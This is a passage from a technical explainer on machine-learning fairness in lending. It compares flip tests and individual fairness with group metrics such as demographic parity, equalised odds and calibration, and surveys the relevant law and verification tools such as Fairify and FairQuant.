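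Ben-David and colleagues therefore require every definition of fairness to be comparative. A decision about one person can be right or wrong, but it is unfair only in relation to decisions about others. On this account, the university that rejects everyone may be acting wrongly, but it isn't unfair.

Fleisher had considered this defense of similar treatment and rejected it. He thinks that fairness is partly about whether people can justify how they treat others, and that we wouldn't correct a rejected applicant who called the university's policy unfair. He also argues that a definition of fairness that permits such policies is less useful for making machine learning ethical. Ben-David and colleagues say that they use the word in a narrow sense, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Whichever sense testers prefer, they can't detect the wrong done to people whom the university rejects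 without reason by comparing similar applicants.

Their second requirement applies only to individual fairness. Any violation must be provable from the treatment of a finite number of people, and adding more people to the population must not cancel the proof. Demographic parity doesn't meet this requirement, because a few more approvals in one group can make the groups' approval rates equal again.

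Local individual fairness compares one person's output with the outputs for similar people, so it is comparative in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't exactly fit the formal definition from Ben-David and colleagues. They require the verdict to depend only on decisions about people in the population, and they count any decision rule as fair if the population contains only one person. If B were the toy lender's only applicant, she would still fail the flip test, because the test compares her with an imaginary person who has s = 0.

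One of their own measures of mistreatment does allow such imaginary people. They warn that it may be too cautious, but anyone it clears is safe from mistreatment in every possible population. The imaginary comparison seems reasonable for the flip test, because the lender's answer shows how the lender decides. The comparison is weaker when the neighbour is someone who could hardly exist.

Two people are enough to show a violation of local individual fairness, so it meets the requirement of finite evidence. In B's case, they are B and her counterpart with s = 0. A tester who reports a violation should therefore include the neighbour's features and output, so that the applicant has specific evidence to show a court or regulator. A small certified radius isn't this kind of evidence, because the certificate may be loose.

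Ben-David and colleagues add that the evidence should identify who suffered the worse treatment, and criticise similarity-based definitions for leaving this out. B and her counterpart both fail the flip test, but only B has a complaint. Similarly, the lender refuses the nearest person who limits A's radius, so A benefits from the difference. The tester can correct this by recording whether the neighbour's outcome is better or worse than the applicant's.

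Even when a test records the direction, a lender can remove complaints without helping anybody. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people of whom only one gets a favourable decision. In a group of ten, the other nine have evidence of unfair treatment. The lender can eliminate all nine complaints by refusing the tenth person, which leaves one applicant worse off and none better off. A tester comparing two versions of a model should therefore check whether the people with complaints received loans.

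## Comparison with demographic parity and other group metrics

A test at one input can show that a lender treated one applicant differently from someone like her, but not that it approves one group more often than another. Group metrics measure that kind of difference. A lender can have equal approval rates across groups and still decide many cases by the sensitive attribute, or ignore the attribute and have very unequal rates.

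### Group metrics and the data they require

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the model approves a person, Y = 1 means the person would repay the loan, and S is the person's group. The vertical bar means "among people with".

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

To check demographic parity, an auditor needs the decisions and group membership for a sample of applicants. Small samples give unreliable results. With 1,000 applicants per group and approval rates near 40%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 percentage points between the groups' rates.

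Equalised odds compares people who have the same true outcome. For both y = 0 and y = 1, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1).

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that covers only those who would repay. An auditor checking equalized odds should measure the gap between the groups separately for repayers and defaulters. Benítez-Peña and colleagues print a formula that averages the two gaps with their signs, so a gap of 0.2 among repayers and one of −0.2 among defaulters would cancel out.

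Calibration concerns predicted probabilities. For every prediction p, it requires

P(Y = 1 | prediction p, S = 0) = P(Y = 1 | prediction p, S = 1) = p.

Of the applicants the model gives a 70% chance of repaying, 70% in each group should repay. Predictive parity is a similar but simpler requirement for yes-or-no decisions, under which the same share of approved applicants should repay in each group.

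Equalised odds and calibration require true outcomes, including those of people the lender refused, which it seldom learns. Calibration also requires enough people at each level of prediction. A test at one input needs neither outcomes nor a sample of other applicants, but the tester has to choose a similarity metric, which none of these group metrics uses. Group metrics can be computed even when the model never receives the sensitive attribute, as long as the auditor knows each person's group.

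### Ten applicants

Let m = 0.6a + 0.8h, the part of the toy lender's score that comes from income and credit history. The full score is then m − 0.3s. Suppose ten people apply:

| Group | m | Score with the s term |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |
| s = 1 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 |

The lender approves two people in each group, or 40%, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly. Yet four of the ten people fail the flip test, because changing s changes the decision for anyone whose m is at least 0 and below 0.3. All four, two from each group, would get loans with s = 0 and be denied them with s = 1.

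If the lender drops the s term, nobody fails the flip test. But the lender now approves everyone with m of at least 0, which is 40% of the s = 0 group and 80% of the s = 1 group.

The other group metrics depend on who would repay. Suppose first that m means the same thing for both groups, and that everyone with m of at least 0 would repay. The lender with the s term then approves both of the s = 0 applicants who would repay, but only two of the four s = 1 applicants who would. Without the s term, the lender approves all six applicants who would repay and nobody else.

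Now suppose m is 0.3 too low for the s = 0 group, perhaps because past discrimination weakened their credit histories. Then people with s = 0 repay if m is at least −0.1, and people with s = 1 repay if m is at least 0.2. Three people in each group would repay.

| Result for s = 0 and s = 1 | With the s term | Without the s term |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 40% and 40% | 40% and 80% |
| People who fail the flip test | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
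| Approvals among repayers, if m means the same for both groups | 100% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| Approvals among repayers, if m understates the s = 0 group | 67% and 67% | 67% and 100% |
| Approvals among defaulters, if m understates the s = 0 group | 0% and 0% | 0% and 50% |

If m understates the s = 0 group, the lender with the s term satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, but four people fail the flip test. In the same case, the lender without the s term violates all three group metrics, although everyone passes the flip test.

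The group metrics also conflict with each other, which led to a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that the tool had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts this history and proves that, when the groups' true rates of the outcome differ, a score can meet at most one of three conditions unless it is useless or perfect. The conditions are that scores have the same distribution in both groups, that they have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in both groups.

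The first and last of these conflict when groups repay at different rates. A calibrated score's average in each group equals the share of that group who repay. In the ten-person example where m means the same for both groups, those shares are 40% and 80%. A calibrated score must average 0.4 in one group and 0.8 in the other, so its distribution can't be the same in both.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that, whenever the groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another. A criterion in their theorem can compare the groups' averages on almost any function of the features, so the violation might be harmless, such as a difference in average height.

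Equal approval rates can also hide a poor choice of applicants. The lender could approve the s = 1 applicants with m of −0.2 and 0.1 and refuse the three stronger ones, and the group's approval rate would still be 40%. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy if the lender later cites the resulting defaults as a reason to avoid the group. They report that some firms face audits of how many minority candidates they interview, but less scrutiny of whether they invite the best ones.

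In another of their examples, one culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and another steers its own towards finance. An employer that looks for economics graduates could hire equally from both cultures and still miss the most talented people from the first. It would also pass a flip test, because it ignores candidates' culture.

### When similar treatment leads to similar rates

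A lender satisfies the Lipschitz condition if any two people's chances of approval differ by no more than the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues showed that, under this condition, the largest possible gap between two groups' approval rates depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the positions of the other group's members.

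We measure the distance between two applicants by the difference in m. The cheapest way to match the groups is then in order, from lowest to highest:

| s = 0 | s = 1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The average distance within pairs is 0.28. Under the Lipschitz condition, the chances of approval in each pair differ by at most the pair's distance, so the groups' average chances differ by at most 0.28. Any other matching would also give a valid limit, but not a tighter one.

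A lender can reach this limit by approving each person with probability 0.5 + m. The chances of approval then range from 10% to 100%, and any two people's chances differ by exactly the distance between those people. The average chance is 42% for the s = 0 group and 70% for the s = 1 group, a gap of 28 percentage points.

By the theorem, the gap cannot exceed the earthmover distance, and some permitted rule produces a gap equal to that distance if no two people are more than 1 apart. The example meets this condition, since its largest distance is 0.9. The proof uses linear programming duality to show that finding the most unequal permitted rule and finding the matching with the smallest average distance are two forms of the same problem. The Lipschitz condition therefore guarantees nearly equal rates if and only if the earthmover distance is small.

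A large earthmover distance allows a gap in approval rates but doesn't guarantee one, since a lender that gives everyone a 50% chance has no gap. The distance also depends on the metric's scale. If we multiply all the metric's distances by five, the earthmover distance becomes 1.4, which doesn't limit the gap because approval rates can't differ by more than 1 anyway. The largest gap that any rule based on m could produce among these ten people is 0.4, because three of the five values of m occur in both groups.

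The lender without the s term has a gap of 40 points, above the limit of 28. The gap can exceed the limit because a fixed cut-off breaks the Lipschitz condition, even if the underlying score is individually fair, as Räz notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023).

The single-draw lottery described earlier shows where the extra 12 points come from. With chances of 0.5 + m, the lottery is equivalent to drawing one random cut-off for m between −0.5 and 0.5. The gap is 40 points for half of the possible cut-offs, 20 points for another 40% and 0 for the rest, so it averages 28 points. The theorem limits this average, but a lender with one fixed cut-off may be using one that gives a 40-point gap.

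Good local results don't rule out a large gap between groups. Without the s term, all ten applicants pass the flip test, but one group's approval rate is still twice the other's.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a method, which they call fair affirmative action, for a lender that wants equal rates even when the groups are far apart. It keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. It matches the members of one group to members of the other so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible, then gives the first group's members the same treatment as their matches.

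In the example, the s = 0 applicant with m = −0.2 would get the same decision as the s = 1 applicant with m = 0.1. If the lender approves s = 1 applicants with m of at least 0, this matching raises the s = 0 group's approval rate to 80%. But the s = 0 applicant with m = −0.2 now gets a loan, while the s = 1 applicant with the same m is still refused. The full method matches each person to a random mixture of people, so that similar members of the same group still get similar treatment.

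### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) begins with an employer whose model favours men. After the employer corrects the model, a man who is refused an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Many researchers regard cases like this as a conflict between individual and group fairness.

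Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue briefly that the conflict is mathematical. Suppose a lender adjusts its existing scores as little as possible until they are statistically independent of group. If the groups' scores differed beforehand, the adjustment has to depend on group. Two people from different groups with identical features and original scores then get different results. The distance between them is 0, so the Lipschitz condition forbids this however large its constant is. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also cite Xu and Strohmer's *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) for the result that, under common conditions, a model can satisfy both kinds of fairness only in trivial cases.

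The ten applicants show what "trivial" means. If a rule uses only m and never gives a person with a higher m a lower chance, it can produce equal rates only by giving everyone the same chance. The values −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 occur in both groups, so they cancel out of the comparison. For equal rates, the chances at −0.4 and −0.1 must then add up to the same total as the chances at 0.4 and 0.5. Since the chance never falls as m rises, those four chances must be equal, and so must the chances at the values between them.

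However, the argument assumes that the rule stays close to the original scores or at least respects their order. Without this assumption, the lender could approve people with probability 1 − |m − 0.1|. This rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition and gives both groups an average approval chance of 78%. But the strongest applicant, with m = 0.5, has a 60% chance, while someone with m = 0.1 is certain of a loan. So individual fairness and demographic parity are compatible here, but only if the lender stops favouring stronger applicants.

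Lenders can also choose a compromise. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) moves each group's scores towards a shared middle distribution, called the barycentre, and uses a setting θ to control how far they move. Xu and Strohmer describe the best trade-off between accuracy and parity as a path to the same kind of barycentre.

For the ten applicants, the barycentre consists of the midpoints of the matched pairs, which are −0.3, −0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35. If the lender moves everyone all the way to the barycentre (θ = 1), both groups have these scores and the lender approves 60% of each. But the two applicants with m = 0.1 now have different scores, 0.25 for the one with s = 0 and −0.05 for the one with s = 1. If the lender moves everyone only a fraction θ of the way, the gap between the groups' average scores is 0.28(1 − θ) and the gap between these two applicants is 0.3θ, so reducing one gap increases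 the other.

Binns argues that the conflict comes from unstated assumptions about why the groups differ, though he doesn't dispute the mathematics. In his example, a college finds that group A applicants have lower test scores than group B applicants. If the college concludes that the difference exists because adversity lowered group A's scores by an average of 100 points, it can either require equal admission rates or use an individual measure that counts a group A applicant with 1500 points as similar to a group B applicant with 1600. Both measures then reflect the same judgement. If the difference comes from applicants' own choices, neither correction has this justification.

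Dwork and colleagues suggest the same kind of adjustment to the metric. In the ten-person example, suppose the tester accepts that m understates the s = 0 group by 0.3 and so measures distance by m − 0.3s. The earthmover distance between the groups falls from 0.28 to 0.02, so similar treatment now guarantees nearly equal average chances of approval. An s = 0 applicant with m = 0.1 counts as identical to an s = 1 applicant with m = 0.4, and the lender with the s term approves both.

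Adjusting the metric resolves the conflict in principle, but it makes tests at one input harder to interpret. Under the adjusted metric, two people who differ only in s are 0.3 apart, so a failed flip test no longer shows that the lender treated identical applicants differently. The tester also has to know the size of the correction. If m understated the s = 0 group by only 0.15, applying the same standard to both groups would give approval rates of 40% and 60%, which satisfies neither demographic parity nor the flip test. Repayment data could help to settle the size, but Binns points out that discrimination can also affect later outcomes, such as graduation rates. People who disagree about what causes a difference between groups will therefore still disagree about which model is fair.

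Binns also argues that individual fairness does not treat people as individuals in a deeper sense, because an individually fair model still judges them by how others with the same features turned out. It generalises as group rules do, but over smaller groups. Räz replies that this depends on the features. If they are detailed enough to tell any two people apart, and the metric puts every pair at distance 1, then every possible model is individually fair.

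Räz's main result is that a lender can preserve individual fairness while deliberately changing how groups fare. Suppose a lender approves people with probability 0.5 + m and wants to harm people with s = 1 without using s. It could cap every chance at 70%. This would affect only two applicants, both with s = 1, whose chances would fall from 90% and 100% to 70%. The average for their group would fall from 70% to 60%, while the other group's would stay at 42%. The cap moves no two people's chances further apart, so the Lipschitz condition still holds, and changing an applicant's s still would not change their chance.

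Räz also shows that a lender can reverse the order of applicants within a range of scores without breaking the condition, as the rule that peaks at m = 0.1 does. These manipulations work only when the groups have different distributions of scores. This fits the earthmover theorem, which implies that any permitted rule must treat groups with similar score distributions similarly on average. Räz concludes that anyone who wants demographic parity has to enforce it separately.

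*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) argues that group criteria can replace individual ones. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their actual rates of the outcome. Eva regards half of this requirement, that the difference in scores be no greater than the difference in rates, as the group version of the Lipschitz condition. The advantage of the group version is that outcome rates provide an obvious measure of how similar two groups are, whereas nobody has a principled way to measure how similar two individuals are.

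Suppose the lender uses 0.5 + m as its prediction that someone will repay. The average predictions for the two groups differ by 28 points. If m means the same for both groups, the repayment rates are 40% and 80%, so the predictions differ by less than the repayment rates do. If m understates the s = 0 group, both groups repay at 60% and the whole 28-point difference is unjustified. Unlike the flip test, base rate tracking can distinguish these two situations, but only if the auditor knows the outcomes.

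Eva admits that the criterion misses some cases. If a lender swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant in the same group, the group's average doesn't change. The Lipschitz condition could expose the swap, given a suitable metric. Eva replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would reveal such swaps if the lender made many of them.

That answer is reasonable for an auditor but not for the strong applicant, because one swap in a group of 10,000 barely changes any error rate, so she would have no evidence of what happened to her. The objection about similarity is also weaker against the flip test than against the full Lipschitz condition, because the flip test requires only the judgement that the sensitive attribute shouldn't count. On balance, Eva shows that group criteria can detect many biased systems, but not that they can replace a comparison for one person.

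### What happens when developers enforce one kind

Wicker and colleagues tested whether training for individual fairness also improves group metrics. They used US census data to train networks to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, had a job or had health insurance, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Their strictest method penalises an upper bound on the average local violation across the population and others close to it. The table compares its gaps between men and women with those of ordinary training:

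| Prediction | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.074 → 0.000 | 0.027 → 0.094 | 0.006 → 0.004 |
| Employment | 0.012 → 0.009 | 0.103 → 0.082 | 0.003 → 0.002 |
| Health insurance | 0.006 → 0.028 | 0.023 → 0.064 | 0.008 → 0.054 |

Wicker and colleagues conclude that this kind of training improves group fairness more often than not, but sometimes makes it considerably worse. Only the strictest method improved it in most cases, reducing five of the nine gaps. A version that penalises a lower bound reduced three, and one that penalises only the local violation at each training example reduced two. The table gives no margins of error, and some of the differences are tiny.

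The income results fit the theory. The experiments used a metric that discounts differences in features that predict gender, so men and women count as more similar, which should narrow the gap in their rates of favourable predictions. But men and women in the census differ in how often they earn over $50,000, and when true rates differ, equal prediction rates conflict with equal error rates. The gap in equalised odds more than tripled. The health insurance results show that the metric doesn't guarantee an improvement even in demographic parity.

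The strictest method also reduced accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with a network trained without the gender feature. A less accurate model may have smaller gaps only because its predictions vary less from person to person.

Enforcing a group metric can make a model treat similar people less alike. Some methods equalise error rates by changing a model's predictions at random, with different probabilities for each group. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can give similar people very different odds of a favourable prediction. The paper proposes replacing the abrupt changes in probability with continuous functions, so that similar people within a group get similar odds. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2022 doctoral thesis which found that improving group fairness can worsen individual fairness in practice.

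Most of the combined methods in their review add two penalties to the model's training objective:

prediction loss + λ₁ × group unfairness + λ₂ × individual unfairness.

The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, and some choices improve both kinds of fairness. This can happen when the original model has faults that worsen both measures, such as a penalty on the weaker group. In the ten-person example, the s term penalises the stronger group, so removing it improves the flip results but worsens parity. If the values of s were swapped, the term would penalise the weaker group, and removing it would improve both. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose λ₁ and λ₂, and most of the evidence comes from a few standard datasets.

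### What each metric can show and what the law requires

The measures answer different questions, so a tester should first decide which question matters.

| Measure | Question | Closest legal idea |
|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Would this person's decision change if only her sensitive attribute were different? | Disparate treatment in US law |
| Fairness radius or violation | Would someone similar to this person get a different decision or score? | Explanation rights in EU law |
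| Demographic parity | Do the groups get favourable decisions at the same rate? | New York City's hiring audits and disparate impact in US law |
| Equalised odds | Do people with the same true outcome get favourable decisions at the same rate in each group? | None of these rules |
| Calibration | Does a prediction mean the same thing in each group? | None of these rules |

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated tools for hiring. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the country. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, an independent auditor must calculate the rate at which a tool selects people of each sex and race, and divide each rate by the rate for the most selected category. The law requires employers to publish the results but sets no pass mark.

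If the toy model screened job applicants, this ratio would be 1.0 with the s term and 0.5 without it, so the model that penalises people for their sensitive attribute would get the better audit result. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

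US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court described a test of causation that closely resembles the flip test. Both involve changing one thing at a time and checking whether the outcome changes. A failed flip test is therefore relevant evidence of disparate treatment, though a court would also consider other evidence.

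Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of disparate impact. Without the s term, the toy model's ratio is only one half. An employer couldn't fix this by adding the s term, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has, since 1991, forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex.

The future of disparate impact is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo from June argues that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and a memo can't repeal the statute, but the memo may affect which cases federal agencies pursue. Employers that rely on group metrics to show compliance should check the current legal position.

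In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a 2025 case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. The original start date was August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay parts of the rules for such systems, so the dates that apply to lenders may have changed.

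Neither EU law requires a fairness radius, but searching for one produces the kind of information the court described. The toy lender could tell applicant C, who has a = −0.5 and h = −0.5, that it would have approved him with a = 0.1 and h = 0.3, a distance of 1.0. If it also told him that the distance would have been 0.7 with s = 0, he would learn how much more the lender requires of people with s = 1.

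## From one input to the whole input space

A lender that wants to promise similar treatment to every future applicant needs global individual fairness. For labels and a chosen distance r, the condition is

f(x) = f(x′) for every x and x′ in the input space with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

The local definition fixes x at one person, so if the global condition holds, everyone has a fairness radius of at least r. For scores, the global violation is the largest local violation over all inputs. The toy lender's global violation is 0.3 + r, because v has that value for every applicant.

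Passing at a few inputs doesn't show that a model is fair everywhere, although a local certificate covers some people nobody tested. Applicant A has a radius of 0.4, so everyone within 0.4 of A gets a loan whatever their value of s, and therefore passes the flip test. Applicant C's certificate covers everyone less than 0.7 away from him. But applicant B, who fails the flip test, is 0.5 from A and 0.92 from C, so neither certificate covers her. A tester who examined only A and C would have two valid certificates and miss the failure at B.

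Testing more people helps, but the tests may still miss parts of the input space where data are scarce. In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) point out that fairness matters especially for minorities, for whom it can be hard to collect a representative test set.

### Why equal labels for all similar pairs force a constant model

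Suppose income and credit history can take any value in some range, and the lender promises the same label to any two people within r = 0.1 of each other. A and C are about 1.41 apart, so we can divide the straight line between them into 15 equal steps of about 0.094. The two people at the ends of each step count as similar, so they must get the same label. A gets a loan, so each person along the line must get one too, including C. But the lender refuses C, so it breaks its promise for at least one of the 15 steps.

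The same argument works for any two inputs and any r above 0, as long as the input space is connected, which roughly means it has no gaps. A smaller r only makes the chain longer. The sensitive attribute doesn't interrupt the chain, because the metric ignores s, so a change in s is a step of length 0. Every input must therefore have the same label, and the only classifiers that satisfy the requirement approve everybody or refuse everybody.

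So in any classifier that isn't constant, some people have a radius of 0 or as close to 0 as we like. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) explain in *FairQuant* why a tester can't get a global guarantee by giving a robustness verifier the whole input space as its region. The verifier would have to prove that everyone gets the same label, which is false for any useful model.

### Three requirements that a useful model can meet

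The first solution requires equal labels only when two people differ in nothing but the sensitive attribute. This is the flip test applied to every input. The chain can no longer link people with different incomes or credit histories, so the lender can still approve A and refuse C.

Kim and colleagues define global fairness this way. It is a narrow property, and a lender can achieve it exactly by leaving s out of the model's inputs. Conversely, if changing s never changes anyone's label, then the label depends only on the other features, so some model without s gives the same labels. Checking the property is useful mainly when someone has already trained a model that receives s.

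A second option is to compare scores and allow a tolerance. If the predicted probability of repayment may change by up to 0.05 within r = 0.1, then 15 steps allow a total change of 0.75 between A and C. A lender whose predictions for A and C differ by 0.9 needs a tolerance of at least 0.06. If the lender then applies a cut-off, two people with nearly equal predictions can still get different decisions.

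Discrete features also break the chain, but only when the gaps between their values exceed the permitted difference. If the lender records credit history in whole years and allows similar people's histories to differ by at most half a year, similar people must have the same history. If it allows a difference of one year, the chain runs from 0 years to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on, and credit history can never affect the label.

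This affects a definition that *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) calls a relaxation, in which two people count as similar if they differ in a sensitive attribute and also, for example, by up to 5 years in age. A model can satisfy this definition for every input only if age makes no difference to anyone's label.

### Searching over pairs of people

A global verifier has to vary both people at once. John and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem in which the verifier looks for the largest difference in output among all valid pairs whose features differ by no more than the set limits. If that difference exceeds the tolerance, the pair is a counterexample, and if the verifier can prove that no pair's difference exceeds it, the model is fair.

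For a linear regression model, the answer can be simple to calculate. Suppose the toy lender uses its score to set an interest rate, and two people count as similar if their values of a and h each differ by at most 0.1, regardless of s. Each feature adds its weight times its largest permitted difference to the gap between their scores, so the largest possible gap is 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.44.

The problem gets harder with integer features and nonlinear models. John and colleagues' exact method for linear models takes exponential time in the worst case. They also show that the problem is NP-hard for polynomials of degree 2 or more. For the nonlinear models they cover, a verdict of "no bias" is always correct, but the verifier may run forever without reaching one.

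Benussi and colleagues extended the search to neural networks. They compute an upper bound on

the maximum of |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ r,

where f gives a probability. They use mixed-integer linear programming, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU fits into this framework with the help of a variable i that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. If the ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output y must satisfy

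y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3i and y ≤ z + (1 − i).

These constraints force y to equal z when i = 1 and 0 when i = 0. The program contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and a constraint that keeps the two people similar.

The last step of the network is a sigmoid, a curve that turns a score into a probability. Robustness verifiers can ignore it because it doesn't affect which label the model predicts, but a fairness verifier that compares two probabilities has to account for it, because the same difference in scores produces a larger difference in probability in the middle of the curve than at its ends. Benussi and colleagues enclose the sigmoid between two chains of straight segments, with an error of around 0.00001 when they use 32 grid points.

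The solver branches on the whole-number variables and discards branches that can't contain the maximum. This can take exponential time, but the solver keeps upper and lower bounds on the maximum, so it can stop early and still give a valid bound. Benussi and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, solvers of this kind have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, but scale remains an important challenge.

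The main experiments used networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, trained without the sensitive features. Such a network passes every flip test automatically, but once r reached 0.25, the computed bound was above 0.5 for each model. Two probabilities more than 0.5 apart must lie on opposite sides of a cut-off at 0.5, so Benussi and colleagues conclude that similar people could get different labels. The bound shows that removing the sensitive features gives no useful guarantee for people who also differ slightly in other ways. It doesn't prove on its own that two similar people with different labels exist, because the method replaces the set of similar pairs with a somewhat larger one.

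### Checking neural networks with a solver

Biswas and Rajan use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. In their main test, which is flip-only, the constraints describe two people with the same ordinary features, different sensitive attributes and opposite labels. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists is a global certificate.

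This is difficult because each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases. The researchers collected 25 networks, with 10 to 318 neurons, that predict credit risk, income or responses to bank marketing. The solver settled only one of the original networks within 30 hours.

The tool Fairify makes the problem smaller before calling the solver. It divides the input space into boxes: 201 for the credit data, 510 for the marketing data and 16,000 for the census data. Within one box, many ReLUs are always off. Fairify identifies these, partly with interval bounds, and deletes them, which doesn't change the network's output in that box. The solver then has 100 seconds to reach a verdict on the smaller network. If it fails, Fairify also deletes neurons that seemed inactive in simulations and tries again. This second deletion can change the network's behaviour, so any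 resulting certificate applies only to the reduced network. The developer would have to deploy that version for the certificate to be useful.

With 30 minutes per network, Fairify falsified 19 of the 25 by finding at least one counterexample for each, and left the other six undecided. Biswas and Rajan then gave those six an hour each and used smaller boxes, which produced counterexamples for three more. In total, Fairify falsified 22 networks, left three undecided and verified none.

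Very different models can receive the verdict "falsified". Fairify settled all 201 boxes for two of the credit networks, which have 23 and 24 neurons. It found counterexamples in 195 boxes for the first network and in two for the second. The counterexamples may also describe unlikely people. In one published pair from the census data, both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week.

The boxes that Fairify certifies are useful even when the whole network fails, because nobody whose input falls in one can fail the flip test. Zhang and Sun describe 15 boxes for one undecided census network as falsified, but Biswas and Rajan list those 15 as certified and the other six they examined as unknown.

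FairQuant reports the share of the input space that it can certify. For each box, it computes one range of outputs for s = 0 and another for s = 1, and then applies three rules:

1. If both ranges are above the cut-off, or both are below it, everyone in the box passes the flip test.
2. If one range is above the cut-off and the other is below it, everyone in the box fails.
3. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the box in two along the feature with the most influence on the output and tries again.

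Suppose the toy lender accepts values of a and h between −3 and 3. After three splits, one box has a between 0 and 3 and h between 1.5 and 3. Scores there range from 1.2 to 4.2 with s = 0 and from 0.9 to 3.9 with s = 1, so the lender approves everyone in the box. FairQuant adds the box, which is 12.5% of the input space, to the certified share.

FairQuant limits the number of splits, because some boxes will always straddle the edge of the region where people fail. With a limit of 20, the smallest boxes are about a millionth of the input space. After a certain depth, such as 15 splits, it also tests up to ten random people in each undecided box and stops splitting that box if one of them fails. Undecided boxes count towards neither total, so the certified share is a lower bound on the true fair share.

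The certified share of inputs can differ from the share of applicants it covers. The toy lender's flip failures occupy a strip that makes up 6.25% of the square, so with enough splits the certified share would approach 93.75%. But the strip runs close to the centre, where most applicants are, so it contains about 12% of applicants under the earlier bell-curve assumption. Kim and colleagues' basic method weights all inputs equally, but they note that it can use a more realistic distribution instead.

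FairQuant is also much faster than Fairify. Kim and colleagues report that it often finishes in seconds on networks where Fairify times out after 30 minutes, having certified at most a tiny fraction of the input space.

Calzavara and colleagues produce human-readable guarantees for models built from decision trees. Their algorithm searches for simple conditions, such as a monthly salary above $4,000, under which the sensitive features can't change the label. It tries short conditions before longer ones. The user can stop it at any time and keep the conditions found so far. If it runs to the end, it can describe every input where the model is fair.

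The toy lender isn't a tree, but it has two conditions of this kind that are easy to find. Everyone with a of at least 0.5 and h of at least 0 gets a loan, whatever s is, and everyone with a and h both below 0 is refused. Under the same bell-curve assumption, these two conditions cover about 40% of applicants. An applicant can tell from a list like this whether the guarantee includes her, which she can't tell from a percentage.

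### Certifying a list of people

A lender may not need a guarantee for every possible input. Ruoss and colleagues try to certify each person in a test set and report the percentage for whom they succeed.

The model combines the encoder described earlier, which learns to place similar people close together, with a classifier that makes the decision from the encoder's output. To certify someone, the organisation that runs the encoder uses mixed-integer programming to find a box around her encoded position that contains the encoded positions of everyone similar to her. The organisation that runs the classifier then proves that every point in the box gets the same label, without needing to see her original data or know the rule for similarity.

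The table shows the percentage of people certified, first with ordinary training and then with the fair encoder. Under the first rule, similar people may differ in chosen categories, such as race. Under the second, each numerical feature may also differ by a small amount.

| Dataset | Different categories only | Categories and small numerical differences |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 79.9% → 100% | 47.5% → 97.6% |
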